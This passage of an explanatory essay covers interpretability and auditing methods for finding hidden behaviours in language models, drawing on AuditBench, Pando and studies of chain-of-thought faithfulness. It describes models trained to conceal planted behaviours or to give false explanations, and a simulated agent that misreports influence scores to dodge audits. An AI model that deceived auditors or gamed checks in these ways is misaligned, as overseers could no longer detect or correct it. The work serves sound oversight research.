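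The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the model under investigation and usually had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), it submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. The team ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Extra tool | Runs that found the behaviour |
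|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that the investigator has begun, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Conversations from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal values towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only prompting and don't examine the network's internals. Without the helper model, they did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the investigator used them badly. In two thirds of the runs where it could continue raw text, the investigator never tried to.

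Tools that read internal values sometimes helped. One such tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a model's internal values into many features that people can label. For one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, it raised the success rate from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, though two of the prompting tools reached 15 in 16. The autoencoder's labels mentioned regulation and criticism of government, so the investigator asked about AI policy, and the model's answers revealed the bias. The investigator didn't need to know whether those features caused the bias.

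The advantage of internal tools also depended on how the models had learned to hide their behaviour. For models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with an internal tool. For models with the stronger training, the rate was 3 to 4 percentage points lower with internal tools than with chat alone.

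An investigator can fail to use a good lead. In the case of the faked programming solutions, the sparse autoencoder highlighted features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. The investigator also wasted time on bad leads, because models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable investigators to make better use of what the tools reveal.

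The scoring gives full marks to an investigator with nine wrong guesses and one right one. This suits discovery if someone can check all ten, but it would not suit an auditor who had to tell a regulator what was hidden in the model and had no way to test the guesses.

Auditors can also get leads from a model's explanation of its decisions, but the explanation may be false. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using hidden rules. Each input had ten labelled fields, and each rule depended on one to four of them. A third of the models learned to explain their true rule, a third learned to cite a false rule based on other fields, and a third had no training in explanation.

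A language model then tried to work out each rule from ten of the decisions, with or without further information. A second language model applied that rule to new inputs.

| Information besides the ten decisions | No training in explanation | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradient scores for the fields | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
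| Scores from relevance patching, a related method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

*Share of new decisions predicted correctly*

Asking the model for explanations was the best method when they were true and the worst when they were false. The two attribution methods helped in every case. Sparse autoencoders and two other ways of reading the network's internals did not reliably help.

The attribution scores mainly helped to identify the fields. For models with no training in explanation, relevance patching raised the score for naming the right fields from 61.6 to 78.4 out of 100, but raised prediction accuracy by only 4.7 percentage points. The language model still had to work out from ten decisions how the fields combined and where the thresholds lay. When the rule had four fields, it predicted 60.8% of new decisions correctly with the scores and 57.2% without them. An attribution can therefore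 give an auditor a good idea of which fields a model uses without revealing much about what it will decide. This doesn't conflict with Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem, which concerns the worst case in a rich class of models, because the models here all follow simple rules.

Knowing that the rules were simple helped predict the models' decisions. A program that couldn't see inside the models but assumed each one followed a decision tree predicted 78.5% of decisions correctly when the explanations were false, almost as many as relevance patching did. This fits Günther and colleagues' finding that what people can learn from an explanation depends on what they already know about the model.

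Zhong and colleagues warn against crediting an internal tool with a discovery that the auditor could have made by asking. They prove a limit on how much a tool can add. Let D be the decisions already observed, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's decision on it. Then

best accuracy with W − best accuracy without W ≤ √( ½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

where I measures how much W reveals about Y to someone who already has D, V and X. If W reveals nothing more, the tool can't improve the best possible prediction. An auditor should therefore compare each internal tool with an equally generous attempt at prompting, and on AuditBench the best prompting tools win that comparison.

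### Locating what produces the behaviour

An engineer who wants to stop the promotion of Lunaria Mousse needs a claim about its cause. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define what would make such a claim faithful. Their definition is relative to a model, an intervention family and a tolerance ξ, and it has two conditions:

- Agreement: for every intervention in the family, the scores predict the change in output to within ξ.
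- Validity: the model's training included, or otherwise prepared it for, the altered states that the interventions create.

If Δ is the observed change and Δ̂ is the change calculated from the scores alone, agreement means |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ.

The fraud flag max(a, b) shows how much the correct attribution depends on the intervention family. Suppose a customer has both signs, and we add the scores of the signs we clear to predict how much the flag will fall.

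| Intervention | Observed fall | Predicted by ablation scores (0, 0) | Predicted by Shapley values (1/2, 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear a | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Clear b | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Clear both | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The ablation scores are exact for a family that contains only single changes, while the Shapley values are off by 1/2. If the family contains only the joint change, the Shapley values are exact and the ablation scores are off by 1. No pair of scores is exact for all three interventions. The smallest tolerance that any pair can meet is 1/3, which only (1/3, 1/3) meets, and neither rule produces that pair.

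Once someone has chosen the interventions and the tolerance, anyone with access to the model can test agreement. But a use such as "locate the cause" leaves some parameters open, including the tolerance.

Madsen and colleagues work for Guide Labs, which trained its own model, Steerling-8B, to meet these conditions. Steerling's training text had some tokens masked, so inputs with masked tokens resemble what it was trained on. Most language models have had no such training, and many deletion tests on them would fail the validity condition. That is a reason to interpret those tests cautiously, but auditors still have to test deployed models that were trained differently. Steerling's token scores also have the same problem as the fraud flag, because each one measures the effect of masking a single token and may not predict the effect of masking two together.

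Researchers who plant a behaviour know what the model does, but not which part of the network does it. N1 and N2 could both result from planting the same fraud flag, although they respond differently to the same repair. The ground truth is a description of the behaviour in AuditBench and a rule about input fields in Pando, and neither specifies which internal component produces the behaviour. Ablation can also miss a component's role when backup paths compensate for its removal.

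Wu and Che checked their claims about location by intervening. They trained a shared dictionary of features on four open models and used it to describe as much as they could of a fifth model's internal values. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the remainder, which they call the residual. A behaviour planted only in the fifth model should show up in the residual, because the shared dictionary has no feature for it. They did this once with Mistral as the fifth model and once with Qwen. Besides the promotion of Lunaria Mousse, they planted advocacy of Ptolemaic astronomy and of the Flying Spaghetti Monster.

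In all six runs, three for each model, the feature that differed most between transcripts with and without the planted behaviour was a feature for that behaviour. On Mistral, the best match ranked 12th with an ordinary sparse autoencoder and 9th with a method that compares two models at a time. Wu and Che did not repeat this comparison on Qwen.

They then pushed each model's internal values away from the top six features while it wrote. On the prompts that had brought out the planted behaviours, the share of answers showing those behaviours fell from 1.000 to 0.000, averaged over the three behaviours and both models.

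This is good evidence that changing the six features together can stop the behaviour. It doesn't show how much each feature contributes, or that all six are necessary. The prediction was also only that the behaviour would become rarer, not by how much, so this test is weaker than the agreement condition. And a change large enough to eliminate the behaviour may move the model's internal values outside their normal range, which would raise doubts about the result's validity.

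The control prompts offer limited reassurance because the planted behaviour was at 0.000 on unrelated prompts both before and after the intervention. This result doesn't show whether the other answers stayed as good. Wu and Che acknowledge that the intervention can make answers generic, and an answer too generic to name a dessert would also count as a success. They describe the test as diagnostic rather than as a finished repair.

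The experiment doesn't test whether an auditor could discover the promotion, either. Wu and Che compared answers that promoted the brand with answers that didn't, so they already knew which prompts to use. An auditor who had never heard of Lunaria Mousse would first have to think of asking about desserts.

### Giving assurance that nothing is hidden

An audit that finds no hidden behaviour is reassuring only if it would probably have found one that was there. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden behaviour, and the audit never raises a false alarm. On AuditBench's easiest group of models, the best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs. At that rate, a clean result lowers the probability of a hidden behaviour from 10% to about 1.5%. On the hardest group, which was trained on conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%. At that rate,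 a clean result lowers the probability to about 8%.

Nobody knows which group a real model resembles, and Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained in many ways. A real model could also be harder to audit than any of theirs. Training a model narrowly in one behaviour tends to leave easily read traces, while a behaviour that emerges from a company's ordinary training may be more diffuse.

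Repeating the audit may help less than expected. If every run had an independent 22.2% chance of success, 16 runs would find the behaviour 98% of the time, but some behaviours are much harder to find than others, and different tools miss different ones. With chat alone, the investigator found a model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and its excessive deference to users in 17. With access to Petri's conversations, it found the concern for animal welfare in 37 runs and the deference in 41. Using a second tool can therefore be more informative than using the first one again.

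The prompts also have to include the situations that trigger the behaviour. One behaviour that Sheshadri and colleagues studied was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally. Chatting with the model rarely revealed this, and no internal tool helped. When the investigator used the tool that generates user messages, the model produced messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator tested how it treated people from different companies. Among models with the weaker training against confessing, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

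Madsen and colleagues include coverage in their definition of an inherently interpretable model. The variables in the explanation must account for at least a fraction ζ of the model's prediction, and the explanation must report what is left over. This requirement is helpful, but an explanation can meet it and still miss some of the model's behaviours. If the explained variables account for 95% of the output on average, a behaviour that appears in one conversation in a thousand could lie entirely in the other 5%. Even a variable that the explanation covers may have an incomplete label. In Madsen and colleagues' example, a variable labelled "sports" also carries information about gender, so the numbers are right but the reader doesn't learn what the model is using.

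The feature atlas has a different gap. If all four reference models flatter their users, a fifth model's flattery will look normal. As in a lending audit, the choice of reference can hide what the auditor is looking for.

The choice of reference models can also make a feature stand out. Wu and Che found a group of residual features in Qwen, none of them planted, about emergency powers, media suspension and law and order. When they suppressed the group, the share of answers on social issues framed around law and order fell from 100% to 42%, and refusals on a set of political prompts fell from 100% to 64%. They stress that this finding is relative to a panel of four Western-trained models, and that a panel with more closely related models might have absorbed the same features into the shared dictionary. The dictionary also left 59% of the variation in Mistral's activations unexplained, and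 73% in Qwen's. An auditor who looked only at the shared features could say little about what the model lacked.

### How the measure shapes the verdict

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An auditor may want to know how often this text identifies what influenced the answer, but the result depends on how the auditor measures it.

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, gave 12 open models questions with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Young then used three classifiers to judge whether the reasoning in those cases acknowledged the hint. A search for set phrases found acknowledgment in 74.4% of cases. When a panel of three language models also judged the cases the search had missed, the rate was 82.6%. When Young asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the hint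 had served as a reason for the answer, the rate was 69.7%.

The classifiers disagreed most about hints that encouraged the model to defer to someone's opinion, where the acknowledgement rate was 97.3% under the panel method and 53.9% under Sonnet. In a typical case, the model's written reasoning mentions that a professor suggested B, works through the chemistry and also arrives at B. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement, but Sonnet doesn't, because the text presents the professor's suggestion as incidental. The choice of classifier also changed the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B fell from first under the panel method to seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third.

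Young doesn't claim that any of the classifiers is correct, and recommends reporting a range. An auditor's purpose can narrow the choice of classifier. An auditor who reads the reasoning for leads should count any mention of the professor, because a mention is enough to prompt a test with the hint removed. An auditor who wants to rely on the model's stated reasons should not count the mention, because the model switched to the professor's answer while claiming to have reached it independently. If a report gives "69.7% to 82.6%" without saying what each figure measures, neither auditor will know which one to use. None of the three classifiers shows what caused an answer, since they analyze only the text.

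How an auditor chooses what to check can also change what a model reports. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider a model that scores each part of its input from 0 to 1 for its influence on the answer. The auditor checks a part by replacing it several times and counting how often the answer changes. The model's penalty is the squared difference between its score for that part and that frequency.

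If an auditor with a limited budget checks only the parts that the model rates as important, the model can avoid checks by rating nothing as important. Suppose replacing a part changes the answer half the time, and each check uses three replacements. An accurate score of 0.5 still incurs an average penalty of 0.083 when the auditor checks it, because three replacements give a noisy estimate. A score of 0 would incur an average penalty of 0.333, but the auditor never checks it. If the auditor instead chooses parts at random, the accurate score has the lower average penalty.

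Zhang and colleagues simulated an agent that minimises its penalty. When the auditor checked parts in proportion to their reported importance, the agent falsely reported that 36.9% of the parts had no influence. When the checks didn't depend on the report, the agent was always truthful. Reserving 10% of the budget for such checks was enough to make about 98% of its scores truthful.

But a 10% reserve isn't always enough. By their formula, if every part changes the answer half the time and each check uses three replacements, the reserve must exceed 25% before reporting honestly beats reporting all zeros. With ten replacements per check, it only has to exceed about 9%.

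Five commercial language models nearly always chose the report with the smaller expected penalty when they could see the penalties, but they adapted much less when they had only a description of the audit rule. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how to design an audit than about how current models behave during one.

Even a well-designed audit rule can only enforce the definition of influence it is based on, which here is the effect of replacing one part at a time. For a customer with both warning signs, the audit would reward a report that neither sign influenced the fraud flag, because replacing either sign alone would leave the flag in place.

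### What an audit report would have to state

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) call for audits of the studies behind such explanations. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right but their methods made them impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues propose an online platform where researchers would keep reviewing one another's experiments after publication and turn good practice into guidelines. They also propose software that traces each claim to its evidence and assumptions.

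The tracing would be especially useful for claims that a model lacks something, such as hidden behaviours. Such a claim depends on a tool's detection rate, which researchers estimate from tests with planted behaviours. If someone later shows that the tool fails on models trained in another way, anyone relying on the claim needs to know. A record of these connections would let them find out without rereading every study.

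The sample guidelines are sensible. They include testing explanations on random slices of the data instead of chosen examples, running the method on a null case such as a random model, and following up correlations with interventions. Testing on a null case could reveal that a method highlights a watermark whether or not the network relies on it. But the guidelines don't require auditors to state what an explanation is for, so an auditor could follow all of them and still present a list of leads as an assurance of safety. Lan and colleagues, who have yet to test their own audit system, say that they don't aim to give specific guidelines and that nobody should trust such a system until people have tested and refined it in practice.

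In Illinois, SB 315 will require audits of frontier AI developers from 2028. Requiring an audit doesn't determine what an explanation in it has to predict, and Lan and colleagues report that interpretability researchers have no widely accepted standard that a regulator could adopt.

Wu and Che would require a report to disclose the reference models, the prompts, the criteria for selecting features, the interventions and their side effects. Young would add the full instructions given to any language model used as a judge. Other requirements depend on what the report's author claims.

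| Claim in the report | What the auditor would have to state |
|---|---|
| The model has this hidden behaviour | The prompts that reveal it, how often it appears, and how often it appears in a comparable model |
| This part of the network produces it | The interventions, the predicted and observed effects, the tolerance, the source of any replacement values, the side effects, and any other parts that pass the same test |
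| The model has no hidden behaviour of a given kind | The situations covered, the detection rate on planted behaviours, how the test models learned and concealed them, the reference models, and what the method left unexplained |
| The model acknowledges what influenced its answers | The classifier, whether it counts mentions or reasons, and how the auditor chose what to check |

In the first row, the auditor doesn't have to say how they found the behaviour, because anyone can run the prompts and see it. In the third row, the auditor has to name a kind of behaviour, since no list of tests could cover everything a model might hide.

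An auditor can fill in most of the table by experiment, but the developer or the regulator still has to decide what tolerance and detection rate are good enough. A detection rate of 80% might be enough for a model that recommends desserts, but a regulator could reasonably demand a higher rate if the same model controlled laboratory equipment.
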